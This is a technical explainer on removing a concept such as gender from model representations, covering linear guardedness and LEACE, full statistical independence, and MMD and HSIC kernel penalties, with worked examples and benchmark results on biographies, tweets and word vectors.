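# Removing a concept from representations by statistical independence: kernel dependence penalties and distribution matching

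## What does it take to remove a concept fully, and why is removing its linear signal not enough?

Concept erasure is a family of machine-learning techniques for removing information about a chosen attribute, or concept, from a model's internal representations. A representation is the vector of numbers that a trained model computes for an input. For instance, Google's text encoder BERT turns a short biography into 768 numbers. From those numbers alone, a classifier can usually predict the person's occupation and almost always their gender. Engineers building a recruitment tool want the occupation information, but the law may require them to remove the gender information, or they may choose to. Researchers also use erasure to estimate how much a model relies on a concept, by removing the concept from the representation and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

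De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected the biographies for *Bias in Bios* (2019). They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, a binary label that they call a simplification. They took the occupation from the first sentence and then removed that sentence, so a classifier has to infer the job from the rest.

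Deleting the words that reveal gender can leave gender bias in a classifier. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", and their occupation classifiers stayed about as accurate as before. But the classifiers still identified the occupations of men and women correctly at different rates, and the gap in each occupation still correlated with its gender balance. For their neural network, this correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.74. The remaining words carried enough information about gender to maintain the gaps.

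Erasure therefore changes the vector, not the text. X denotes the original vector, S the concept to remove (here gender), and Y the task label to keep (here profession). An erasure function, or eraser, turns X into a new vector Z. Post-hoc erasure keeps BERT frozen and applies the eraser to stored vectors, so later users receive Z instead of X. Other methods retrain the encoder, which requires access to it.

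To test an eraser, researchers train a new classifier, the probe, to predict S from Z. Leakage is the probe's accuracy compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value of S. Utility is the other information that remains in Z, usually measured by the accuracy of a second classifier that predicts Y from Z. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measured both on unmodified BERT vectors with small neural networks. The networks predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy, against a chance level of 53.5%, and profession with 80.0% accuracy. A good eraser would lower the gender accuracy to about 53.5% and keep the profession accuracy as close to 80% as possible.

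### Linear guardedness

Early attempts to remove a concept trained an encoder against an adversary, a classifier that tries to recover the concept, but new classifiers could often recover it afterwards. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), many researchers then settled for preventing only linear classifiers from recovering the concept, because that problem is more tractable.

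It is tractable enough to have an exact answer, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023). A linear predictor computes its scores as b + Az, with a constant vector b and a weight matrix A. A loss is convex in the prediction if the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average of the losses; squared error and the log loss of logistic regression both qualify. Linear guardedness is the state in which no linear predictor of S achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. The theorem is that this state holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector:

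E(Z | S = s) = E(Z) for every value s.

One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, which is the convexity condition applied to an expectation. For any linear predictor, the average loss over the inputs of a single class is at least the loss at their average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is the prediction at the class mean. If all classes share a mean m, it is b + Am for every class, so the predictor does no better than always guessing b + Am.

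The converse has a short proof for a binary concept. Let S be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let a logistic regression predict S from Z. With its weights at zero, the best constant output is p, and the gradient of the expected log loss with respect to the weights is E((p − S)Z) = p(E(Z) − E(Z | S = 1)). If no linear predictor beats this constant guess, the gradient must be zero, so the mean of Z in the class S = 1 must equal the overall mean.

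Belrose and colleagues also state the condition in terms of covariance. Each coordinate of Z must have zero covariance with each class indicator, which is 1 for members of the class and 0 otherwise. The two versions are equivalent because a coordinate's covariance with the indicator of class s is P(S = s) times the difference between its mean in that class and its overall mean.

The paper's eraser, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), is the affine map that equalises the class means while moving the vectors least in mean squared distance. It first whitens X, rescaling and rotating it so that all directions have unit variance and no two covary. It then projects away the directions in which the whitened vector covaries with S, and undoes the whitening. For a binary concept, it removes only one of BERT's 768 dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues tested it on biographies, logistic regression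 could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Saillenfest and Lemberger trained the same kind of small neural network as before on vectors after LEACE, and it still predicted gender with 98.6% accuracy, down from 99.4%. Profession accuracy was 79.8%. LEACE had removed the linear signal, as its theorem guarantees, but it left almost all the information that a slightly more flexible, nonlinear classifier needs to predict gender.

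How much this matters depends on who will use the vectors. Belrose and colleagues point to evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces, and suggest that erasing a concept inside a network may not need fundamentally nonlinear methods. A probe that recovers the concept does not refute them, because it shows that the information is present but not that the original network uses it. But they also say that when a class of predictors cannot recover the concept, this rules out a model using it only if the class is expressive enough relative to that model. Someone who releases vectors with gender removed for others to train on cannot assume that they will use only linear models.

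### The smallest counterexample

A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Class A inputs map to −1 or +1 with equal probability, class B inputs all map to 0, and the two classes are equally common. Both class means are 0, so linear guardedness holds.

A logistic regression that predicts 50:50 for every point has a log loss of 0.693. If it gives the input a weight of 1, so that larger values count as evidence for A, the loss on the B points stays the same. The loss on the A points falls to 0.313 at +1 but rises to 1.313 at −1, so the average over class A rises to 0.813. A negative weight raises the loss in the same way, with the two groups of A points swapped, so training returns the weight to zero.

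The square of the input is 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B, so a threshold at one half separates the classes perfectly. Membership of A has zero covariance with the input but a covariance of 1/4 with its square. A small neural network can learn the square, or the absolute value, on its own.

The same example shows that a linear classifier can sometimes detect a linearly guarded concept, although linear guardedness is often described as ruling this out. A linear classifier that labels every original number above 0.5 as A and the rest as B gets all of B and half of A right, for 75% accuracy where chance is 50%. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex losses. The error rate is not convex because each prediction switches abruptly between wrong and right at the threshold. Logistic regression, which minimises log loss, ends up at the constant guess, but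 a linear rule tuned directly for accuracy need not.

Equalising the spread of the classes as well as their means, as covariance-matching methods do, would fix this example, but two classes with the same mean and spread can still differ in skew. Matching skew too would still leave other properties of the distributions that can differ, and the same is true of each statistic added after that.

### Full erasure

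Full erasure asks for statistical independence of Z and S. For every region R of the representation space and every concept value s,

P(Z in R and S = s) = P(Z in R) · P(S = s).

If the concept is discrete and each of its values has positive probability, dividing both sides by P(S = s) gives P(Z in R | S = s) = P(Z in R). The distribution of representations among inputs that share a concept value, called the class-conditional distribution, is therefore the same for every value. Multiplying by P(S = s) reverses the step, so for a discrete concept, independence is equivalent to equal class-conditional distributions. In the running case, the cloud of erased vectors for women must match the cloud for men in shape and density as well as centre. The −1, 0, +1 example fails this requirement because one class occupies points that the other does not.

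*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, an October 2026 paper, makes the same distinction between erasers that remove linear predictability and erasers that make class-conditional distributions indistinguishable. The second, stronger requirement can be optimised using two kernel measures, MMD, which measures the distance between distributions, and HSIC, which measures the dependence between two variables.

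If Z and S are independent, then P(S = s | Z = z) = P(S = s), so no predictor of S from Z can beat the best constant guess under any loss. Conversely, if no predictor beats the best constant guess under log loss, then Z and S are independent. This is because the best possible predictor outputs the true conditional probabilities, and its improvement over the constant guess equals the mutual information between Z and S, which is zero only under independence. The same is not true of accuracy. Suppose 70% of inputs belong to one class, and the probability of that class given Z varies between 60% and 80%. The best guess is always that class, so accuracy stays at the 70% chance level even though Z carries information about S.

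When Z is independent of S, so is anything computed from Z alone. An occupation classifier that uses only Z would therefore predict each profession at the same rate for men and women. If men and women in the data hold different jobs, this must reduce the classifier's accuracy.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) caution in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that an eraser can shuffle the points of different classes so thoroughly that a weak probe fails, even though the concept is still present. If the shuffle is a fixed, invertible map, a stronger classifier may still undo it. The concept is erased only when the representations have the same distribution in every class.

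When LEACE appeared, it was an open question whether this state could be reached without destroying the representation. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that finding a nondestructive edit that prevents every nonlinear adversary from recovering S is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. They note that, in the worst case, X could contain S in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the cipher. Such an edit may still be possible for the vectors that language models produce, since the argument only concerns the worst case.

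### Why independence alone is too cheap

Mapping every input to the same vector trivially achieves full erasure, since a constant Z is independent of gender, profession and everything else. The definition of guardedness in *LEACE* uses this case as its baseline, and the proofs compare the best loss on the data with the best loss on a vector that is always zero. To avoid this trivial solution, every practical method also needs a term or constraint that preserves information, and much of the difference between methods comes from which one they use.

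LEACE keeps the edit small. Saillenfest and Lemberger restrict the eraser to orthogonal projections of a chosen rank, partly to rule out constant maps. Akbari and colleagues add terms that reward dependence between Z and the information worth keeping. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, make preservation part of the goal. Their "perfect nonlinear guardedness" requires that Z be independent of S and that no other deterministic function of X independent of S have more mutual information with X. A constant Z meets the first requirement but fails the second whenever some function of X that is independent of S has nonzero mutual information with X.

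What a method can preserve also depends on which labels are available. Every eraser here learns from examples with known concept values. Supervised erasure also uses the task labels Y, such as profession, so it can specifically preserve information about them. Unsupervised erasure has no access to Y, so it has to retain as much of X as possible in the hope that this includes the useful information. The distinction applies to linear methods too. Holstege and colleagues built a supervised relative of LEACE that equalises the class means while leaving the covariance between the representation and Y unchanged. They also proved that if one refits a linear classifier without regularisation, all projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions. Preserving the covariance therefore helps only when the classifier stays fixed or its training penalises large weights.

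### The benchmarks and their chance levels

Most of the evidence on nonlinear erasure in text comes from four datasets. Akbari and colleagues report the class shares given below for Bias in Bios and for the first and third rows of tweets. The balanced set and the word vectors come from Saillenfest and Lemberger.

| Benchmark | Concept S | Chance level for S | Task Y | Chance level for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
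| Bias in Bios | gender, 2 values | 53.7% (male) | profession, 28 values | 30% (professor) |
| DIAL-Sentiment | race by dialect, 2 values | 63.07% (Standard American English) | happy or sad | 54.57% (happy) |
| DIAL-Sentiment, balanced version | race by dialect, 2 values | 50% | happy or sad | 50% |
| DIAL-Mention | race by dialect, 2 values | 50% | whether a tweet mentions another user | 50% |
| GloVe gender set | gender association of a word, 3 values | 33.3% | none | n/a |

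The chance level for gender in the biographies is 53.5% in one paper and 53.7% in another because it varies slightly with the data split. Chance levels differ far more between the two versions of DIAL-Sentiment. A probe accuracy of 60% for race would indicate clear leakage on the balanced version but would be below chance on the other, so leakage figures are hard to interpret without the chance level.

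The DIAL sets consist of tweets whose "race" label records whether the text resembles African-American English or Standard American English. Because these labels are proxies based on dialect and not self-reported race, as Simai and colleagues stress, an eraser that succeeds on DIAL has removed a dialect signal.

GloVe is an older kind of representation that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers. The gender set holds 21,996 words, selected from the 150,000 most frequent as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. There is no task to predict, so researchers measure utility by how well each word keeps its neighbours and how well similarities between words still agree with human ratings. The labels depend on how far a word's vector extends along a single "gender direction", computed from pairs of gendered words, so linear erasure should suffice here if it suffices anywhere. After LEACE,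 however, the neural probe of Saillenfest and Lemberger still sorted the words into the three groups with 81.1% accuracy, and told male-biased from female-biased words 96.3% of the time. On the balanced DIAL tweets, LEACE lowered the probe's accuracy for race from 88.0% to 84.5%.

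## How do MMD and HSIC measure dependence, and when does zero mean independence?

Full erasure requires the erased vectors of women and men to have the same distribution, but comparing the distributions region by region is infeasible in 768 dimensions. MMD and HSIC replace that comparison with a single number that researchers can estimate from a sample and reduce by gradient descent. Both extend covariance, which measures only linear dependence.

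### From covariance to functions

The concept label S is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the input's class and 0 elsewhere. For gender, the label for a woman is (1, 0) and the label for a man is (0, 1). The cross-covariance matrix C holds the covariance of every coordinate of S with every coordinate of the representation Z, so for gender and BERT vectors it has 2 rows and 768 columns. If u is a unit vector in representation space and v is a unit vector in label space, then vᵀCu is the covariance between the projection of Z onto u and the projection of S onto v.

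A linear test of dependence finds the largest covariance between a pair of directions, which equals the top singular value of C. Akbari and colleagues develop HSIC from this starting point and add up the squares of all the singular values, so that weaker pairs of directions also count. The total equals the sum of the squared entries of C, so it is zero exactly when every coordinate of Z has zero covariance with every class indicator, which is the condition for linear guardedness.

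This measure therefore misses everything that linear guardedness misses, including the earlier example with class A at −1 and +1 and class B at 0. The square of the input separates those classes, so one could add squares and products of coordinates to Z before taking covariances. But 768 coordinates have 295,296 squares and pairwise products, and adding them would still leave out cubes and higher powers.

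A kernel avoids writing the list out. It is a function k(z, z′) that scores the similarity of two points and equals the inner product of their feature vectors φ(z) and φ(z′). For a single number z, the quadratic kernel (1 + zz′)² is the inner product of the features (1, √2·z, z²), so one multiplication and one squaring do the work of all three features. The linear kernel zz′ has z itself as its only feature. The Gaussian kernel is

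k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is the bandwidth. The score is 1 for identical points, 0.61 for points one bandwidth apart and 0.14 for points two bandwidths apart. Its feature vector is infinitely long, but the score still takes one line to compute.

Each kernel also defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A function f in this space is a weighted combination of the features, f(z) = ⟨f, φ(z)⟩, and its norm ‖f‖ is the length of its weight vector. For the Gaussian kernel, these functions are sums of Gaussian bumps and limits of such sums.

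We can now replace the direction u with a function f of the representation and the direction v with a function g of the concept, and look for the pair whose outputs covary most. The matrix C becomes the cross-covariance operator, which contains the covariances between the features of Z and the features of S. The best pair is again its top pair of singular vectors, which are now functions. Akbari and colleagues call f and g witness functions because they turn a nonlinear dependence between Z and S into an approximately linear one between f(Z) and g(S).

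The search needs a limit on the norms of f and g. Multiplying f by ten multiplies the covariance by ten, so without a limit there is no maximum. The limit also matters for finite samples, because without it a function with a sharp spike at every sampled vector from a woman, and zero elsewhere, would separate the two samples even if both came from the same distribution.

Requiring the function to have unit norm rules out such spikes at any fixed bandwidth. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the values of a unit-norm function at two points can differ by at most √(2 − 2k(z, z′)) under the Gaussian kernel. For points a tenth of a bandwidth apart, that is about 0.1. As Akbari and colleagues acknowledge, this constraint assumes that any dependence worth finding has a smooth structure.

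### Mean embeddings and MMD

For a concept with two values, the witness function f only has to have different averages in the two classes. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses this idea to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the two averages of f over all functions f with norm at most 1.

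No search is necessary, because the maximum has a closed form. The mean embedding of class s is its average feature vector, μ_s = E(φ(Z) | S = s). Since f is linear in the features, its average over the class is ⟨f, μ_s⟩. The difference between classes A and B is then ⟨f, μ_A − μ_B⟩, and the best unit-norm f points along μ_A − μ_B. Therefore

MMD = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖.

Squaring and expanding the norm leaves only kernel scores:

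MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b),

where a and a′ are independent draws from class A, and b and b′ from class B. MMD² is large when points resemble members of their own class more than members of the other.

In the running example, the linear kernel averages to zero in all three terms, so MMD² = 0. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, two draws from A are equal half the time and two units apart otherwise, so their average score is 0.568. Two draws from B are always equal and score 1. A draw from A and a draw from B are always one unit apart and score 0.607. MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.355.

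Up to scaling, the witness function at a point t is the average similarity of t to class A minus its average similarity to class B. In the example, it equals −0.39 at 0 and −0.04 at −1 and +1. Adding a constant to the function would change nothing, because only the difference between its averages over the two classes matters, and that difference is 0.355. The function dips where B lies and rises on both sides, much like t², although t² was not supplied as a feature.

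Gretton and colleagues plotted the witness function for a harder pair, a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with equal means and variances, using 20,000 sampled points. The function was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

With a finite sample, the obvious estimate replaces each expectation with an average over all pairs of points. This estimate is too high on average, because it includes the similarity of each point to itself, which is always 1 under a Gaussian kernel. The unbiased estimator leaves those self-pairs out. For m vectors a_i from one class and n vectors b_j from the other, it is

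[1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(a_i, a_j) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(b_i, b_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(a_i, b_j).

If a sample contains two points from each class of the example, the two A points coincide half the time, and the unbiased estimate is 0.787. Otherwise one lies at −1 and the other at +1, and the estimate is −0.078. These two values average to the true squared distance, 0.355, whereas the estimate that includes self-pairs averages 0.571. The unbiased estimate can therefore be negative even when the classes differ, although the squared distance itself cannot.

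### HSIC as total squared covariance

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*. It is the sum of the squared singular values of the cross-covariance operator:

HSIC(Z, S) = σ₁² + σ₂² + …

The subscripted σ's here are singular values, not bandwidths. In a companion paper, *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*, Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005) proposed the constrained covariance, which uses only the covariance of the best pair of functions. With one-hot labels, a concept with m values gives at most m − 1 nonzero singular values. For binary gender there is only one, so HSIC is the square of the best pair's covariance. With three or more classes, HSIC also counts the weaker pairs.

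HSIC can also be written as the squared MMD between the joint distribution of Z and S and the product of their separate distributions. Spagnol, Le Riche and Da Veiga (2018) write it this way in *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection*, where they use it to find which inputs of an engineering model matter. One could sample from the product distribution by shuffling the labels among the vectors. If shuffling leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged, the labels are independent of the vectors.

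To estimate HSIC from n labelled vectors, one fills an n × n matrix K with the kernel scores between representations and another, L, with the scores between labels. With one-hot labels and a linear kernel, an entry of L is 1 if two inputs share a concept value and 0 otherwise. The centring matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a column of ones, subtracts averages. The estimate is

trace(KHLH) / n².

Four points from the example lie at −1, +1, 0 and 0. Centring turns the label scores into +½ for pairs in the same class and −½ for pairs in different classes. The Gaussian scores add up to 6.271 for same-class pairs, counting each point paired with itself, and 4.852 for different-class pairs. Half the difference is 0.709, and dividing by 16 gives an HSIC of about 0.044.

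This estimator is also biased upward, because it keeps the self-pairs. In *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018) use HSIC to train representations that are independent of nuisance variables. They put the bias at order 1/n and consider it negligible for large batches. Some papers divide by (n − 1)² instead of n², which makes little difference at those batch sizes.

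### The link for a discrete concept

For a discrete concept, HSIC reduces to distances between mean embeddings. The part of the cross-covariance operator that belongs to class s is the covariance between the features of Z and the indicator of that class. Let p_s be the share of inputs in class s, and μ = Σ p_s μ_s the mean embedding of all inputs together. The average of the features times the indicator is p_s μ_s, and the product of their separate averages is p_s μ. The covariance is therefore p_s(μ_s − μ), and adding up the squared lengths gives

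HSIC(Z, S) = Σ_s p_s² ‖μ_s − μ‖².

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) derive this formula with a linear kernel in *FairSplit*, a paper on training classifiers to rely less on sensitive attributes. The algebra is the same with kernel features.

With two classes of shares p and 1 − p, the overall mean lies on the line between the two class means. Its distance is (1 − p)·MMD from the first and p·MMD from the second. Both classes contribute p²(1 − p)²·MMD², so

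HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² MMD².

For classes of equal size the factor is 1/8, so the 0.355 in the example becomes the 0.044 computed from the matrices. Spagnol and colleagues code a binary label as a single 0 or 1 instead of a one-hot pair, which keeps only one of the two equal terms and halves the value. Published HSIC values for the same data can therefore differ by a factor of two just because the labels are coded differently.

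For a binary concept, the two measures differ only by a constant factor that depends on the class shares. The factor is 0.125 when the classes are equal, 0.124 for gender in the biographies, where they are nearly equal, and 0.109 on the unbalanced version of DIAL-Sentiment. If one class makes up only 5% of the data, the factor falls to 0.0045, so the same distance between the classes produces an HSIC about 28 times smaller than with equal classes. A penalty with a fixed weight then puts much less pressure on the eraser to match the rare class's distribution to that of the other class.

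Shkabrii and colleagues prove that the largest distance between any two groups' mean classifier outputs is at most a constant times √HSIC, and that the constant is at most √2 divided by the smallest group's share of the data. The same proof, applied to kernel features, bounds the largest MMD between any two groups. For two equal groups, the constant is 2.8. For the four gender and age groups in their data from COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, the smallest share is 5% and their formula for the constant gives about 20. An HSIC of 0.0001 would therefore guarantee an MMD below 0.03 for two equal groups, but only below about 0.2 for the COMPAS groups.

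With three or more classes, the weights can behave in a less obvious way. Lopez and colleagues proved that HSIC with a same-class label kernel is a weighted sum of squared MMDs between pairs of classes. Expanding the formula above gives the weight for classes s and t as

p_s p_t (p_s + p_t − Σ_r p_r²).

This weight is positive for classes of equal size, but it can be negative for two rare ones. With shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, the weight is about 0.006 for each pair that includes the common class and −0.002 for the two rare classes. If the rare classes stay at the same distance from the common one, HSIC falls as they move away from each other. HSIC is still zero only when all three mean embeddings coincide, but minimizing it can push the rare classes apart before they reach that point. The erasure loss of Saillenfest and Lemberger avoids this by summing the squared MMDs of all pairs without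 weights.

### When zero means independence

Given these formulas, whether zero means independence depends on whether equal mean embeddings imply equal distributions. They do when the kernel is characteristic, which means that no two different distributions have the same mean embedding. If all the μ_s are equal under such a kernel, the class-conditional distributions are equal, so Z and S are independent.

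The linear kernel is not characteristic, since its mean embedding is the mean. Neither is the quadratic kernel, whose embedding captures only means and covariances. For example, if class A stays at −1 and +1 but class B is 0 with probability ¾ and −2 or +2 with probability ⅛ each, both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so the quadratic kernel can't distinguish them. The table compares this version with the original example, for equally common classes and a Gaussian bandwidth of 1.

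| Kernel on Z | Original example: MMD² | Original example: HSIC | Equal variances: MMD² | Equal variances: HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.355 | 0.044 | 0.148 | 0.018 |

The sizes of the nonzero values can't be compared between rows because each kernel has its own scale. The important difference is which values are zero, and only the Gaussian kernel has no zeros.

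According to *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019), Gretton and colleagues first proved that zero HSIC implies independence for universal kernels, whose functions can approximate any continuous function on a compact set. Characteristic kernels, a broader class, extended the result to unbounded spaces such as the one BERT's vectors occupy. The 2012 paper by Gretton and colleagues contains a proof for MMD with universal kernels on compact sets, and cites work by Fukumizu and colleagues showing that the Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic on all of ℝᵈ.

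HSIC uses a second kernel, on the labels. Gretton (2015) showed in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* that zero HSIC implies independence if each kernel is characteristic on its own variable. A linear kernel on one-hot labels meets this condition because the mean of a one-hot vector is the list of class probabilities, which is the whole distribution of S.

A careless coding of the labels can break the guarantee. Suppose the three GloVe word classes are coded as −1 for male-biased, 0 for neutral and +1 for female-biased, with a linear kernel on that number, and an eraser sends every neutral word to one point and all the others to a second point. Any probe can pick out the neutral words, but HSIC is exactly zero, even with a Gaussian kernel on Z, because the male-biased and female-biased words share a point and their contributions to the covariance cancel. One-hot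 coding the labels avoids this problem.

According to *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* (2017), characteristic kernels are not always enough to establish joint independence among three or more variables. The two-variable result still applies to erasing gender and race together if each combination of the two is treated as one value of a single concept.

All these guarantees apply to the true distributions. On a finite sample, the biased HSIC estimate is usually above zero even under independence, and the unbiased MMD² estimate can be zero or negative even when the classes differ. Using a characteristic kernel also doesn't establish how small a nonzero value must be for a probe to fail.

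### Distance covariance and mutual information

Statisticians developed a parallel pair of measures from distances between points. The energy distance between two distributions is 2E‖a − b‖ − E‖a − a′‖ − E‖b − b′‖, and distance covariance applies the same idea to the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2013) showed that energy distance corresponds to MMD, and distance covariance to HSIC, with the kernel ½(‖z‖ + ‖z′‖ − ‖z − z′‖).

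In the original example the energy distance is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, and MMD² with this kernel is half that. The kernel is characteristic and has no bandwidth to set. But it belongs to a larger family, and *Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels* (2012) notes that it may not give the most sensitive test.

Mutual information is also zero only under independence, but computing it requires the densities of Z or a learned approximation to them, whereas HSIC requires only similarities between pairs of points. Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues connected the two approaches in 2005 with their kernel mutual information. Near independence, it is an upper bound on an estimate of mutual information obtained by smoothing the sample into a density.

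When HSIC is above zero, it can change while mutual information stays the same. Simai and colleagues prove that for fixed Gaussian kernels, no function converts HSIC into mutual information for all distributions. They prove this by multiplying one variable by a constant. This is reversible, so it leaves mutual information unchanged, but HSIC shrinks towards zero as the constant does. In the running example, Z determines S, and the mutual information is one bit. Moving the points of class A from ±1 to ±0.1 leaves it at one bit, while the Gaussian MMD² at bandwidth 1 falls from 0.355 to 0.00007. An eraser could therefore satisfy an HSIC penalty by shrinking its output, unless the training procedure fixes the scale of Z or adapts the bandwidth to it.

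## How are these measures turned into a training penalty, and what can go wrong?

To train an eraser with MMD or HSIC, researchers add the measure to a loss that rewards keeping information. The eraser's parameters then minimise

L(Z) + λ · D(Z, S),

where L is large when Z has lost information worth keeping, D is an estimate of MMD² or HSIC, and the weight λ sets how much dependence costs. Each training step takes a batch of stored vectors, computes both terms and moves the parameters down the gradient of the sum. There is no second network to train against the eraser, because the kernel formulas already contain the best witness function.

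When the task loss L and the penalty λD conflict, a finite weight λ leaves some dependence behind, because D is a squared distance and its slope is zero at independence. Suppose that moving the mean embeddings of two classes a distance δ apart lowers L by gδ. The objective then changes by −gδ + λδ², which is lowest at δ = g/(2λ), so doubling λ halves the remaining distance. Training at several weights and plotting utility against leakage gives a trade-off curve.

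### From fair autoencoders to trade-off curves

Penalties of this form come from fair representation learning, in which the encoder learns to produce vectors that do not reveal a sensitive attribute. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) trained an encoder to turn the input into Z and a decoder to rebuild the input from Z and S. Because the decoder receives S separately, Z does not have to contain it. Information about S can still enter Z, particularly when Y correlates with S and the model also learns to predict Y from Z. They therefore added a weighted penalty on the squared MMD between the Z vectors of the two groups.

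For an attribute with more than two values, they compare each group with all inputs pooled. In the notation of the HSIC formula for a discrete concept, their penalty is Σ_s ‖μ_s − μ‖². This is HSIC without the weights p_s², so a rare group counts as much as a common one.

The penalty reduced leakage but did not reach independence. On Amazon product reviews, the model predicted sentiment and S was the product category. Over twelve pairs of categories, a random forest predicted the category from Z with 53% to 56% accuracy and logistic regression with 56% to 60%, where chance is 50%. On photographs of 38 people under five lighting directions, accuracy at predicting the direction fell from 96% to 57% for logistic regression and from 95% to 44% for the random forest, where chance is 20%. Accuracy at recognising the person rose from 78% to 85%, since lighting only hinders recognition. In both experiments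 logistic regression, which is linear, predicted S more accurately than the nonlinear random forest, which suggests that differences between the class means remained.

Louizos and colleagues also warned that training without task labels can produce a representation that is useless for predicting Y if Y correlates with S. Their main model therefore also learns from Y, an early form of supervised erasure. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) reuses the MMD penalty and points out that it matches the distributions of the groups while still allowing individuals to differ, so a woman's vector does not have to match any particular man's.

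Researchers in this field began using HSIC in the same years. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) reviews two earlier methods. Pérez-Suay and colleagues (2017) used a kernel method that finds a single point on the trade-off curve. Quadrianto and colleagues (2019) trained a network with an HSIC penalty by gradient descent, which cannot guarantee the best solution because the objective is not convex. A poor result from such a method could mean that the two goals conflict or only that the optimiser failed to find the best solution.

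To separate these explanations, Sadeghi and colleagues looked for an objective that they could solve exactly. They minimise (1 − λ) times a task loss plus λ times a dependence measure Dep(Z, S), and vary λ from 0 towards 1. In place of the task loss they use −Dep(Z, Y), or −Dep(Z, X) when there are no task labels. Each coordinate of Z is a weighted sum of kernel scores between the input and the training points. HSIC would apply another kernel on top of Z, and this nesting rules out an exact solution, so they transform only S:

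Dep(Z, S) = Σ_j Σ_β Cov(Z_j, β(S))²,

where β runs over a basis of functions of S. Each covariance is linear in the encoder's weights, which makes the whole objective quadratic. Once a constraint fixes the scale of the encoder, the best weights are the top eigenvectors of a matrix, for every λ.

With this simplification, Dep(Z, S) for a discrete concept is zero exactly when every coordinate of Z has the same mean in every class. This condition is only linear guardedness of Z, so the measure misses the −1, 0, +1 example. Sadeghi and colleagues justify the measure by assuming that low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately normal. Akbari, Boddeti and colleagues later restored the kernel on Z and gave up the exact solution. They cite a 2024 paper by Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, as an earlier use of HSIC for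 this purpose.

### Independence overall or within each task label

So far the target has been marginal independence: Z has the same distribution for men and women overall. A different target is conditional independence given Y, under which Z has the same distribution for men and women within each profession, but may differ between them overall. Writing P_s for the distribution of Z in group s, and P_{s,y} for its distribution among members of that group with task label y, the penalties are

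marginal: Σ_{s<t} MMD²(P_s, P_t)

conditional: Σ_y P(Y = y) Σ_{s<t} MMD²(P_{s,y}, P_{t,y}).

The HSIC penalty for the marginal target is HSIC(Z, S). For the conditional target, HSIC(Z, S) is computed separately among the inputs with each task label, then averaged over the labels. With characteristic kernels, each penalty is zero exactly when its target holds.

Marginal and conditional independence lead to different fairness criteria for a prediction Ŷ computed from Z alone. Marginal independence gives demographic parity, meaning that P(Ŷ = y) is the same in every group. Conditional independence gives equal error rates across groups. For example, among surgeons, the classifier recognises the same share of women as of men, and it gives each wrong label to women and men at the same rate.

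Published values of demographic parity are not always directly comparable. Saillenfest and Lemberger add up the differences in prediction rates over all labels, whereas Akbari and colleagues average them. For classifiers trained on unmodified BERT representations of biographies, they report 0.57 and 0.0204 respectively. These values differ by a factor of about 28, which is the number of professions used as labels.

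When the task label and the concept correlate, the targets conflict. Akbari and colleagues created such a correlation in DIAL-Sentiment by making 80% of the happy tweets African-American English and 80% of the sad ones Standard American English. A representation that contains only the sentiment meets the conditional target, but a classifier can still use it to predict race with 80% accuracy if the sentiments are equally common.

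Under the marginal target, a classifier has to label the same share q of tweets as happy in both dialect groups. For q between 20% and 80%, it can be right on at most q + 20% of the African-American English tweets and 120% − q of the others, an average of 70%. For any other q, the highest possible average is lower.

When Akbari and colleagues' eraser had lowered race accuracy to about 55%, sentiment accuracy was 57.8% on this skewed sample, compared with 74.5% on a sample without skew. They attribute the difference to a biased estimate of HSIC. Part of it comes from the independence requirement itself, because on tweets with this skew even an exact HSIC would limit sentiment accuracy to 70%.

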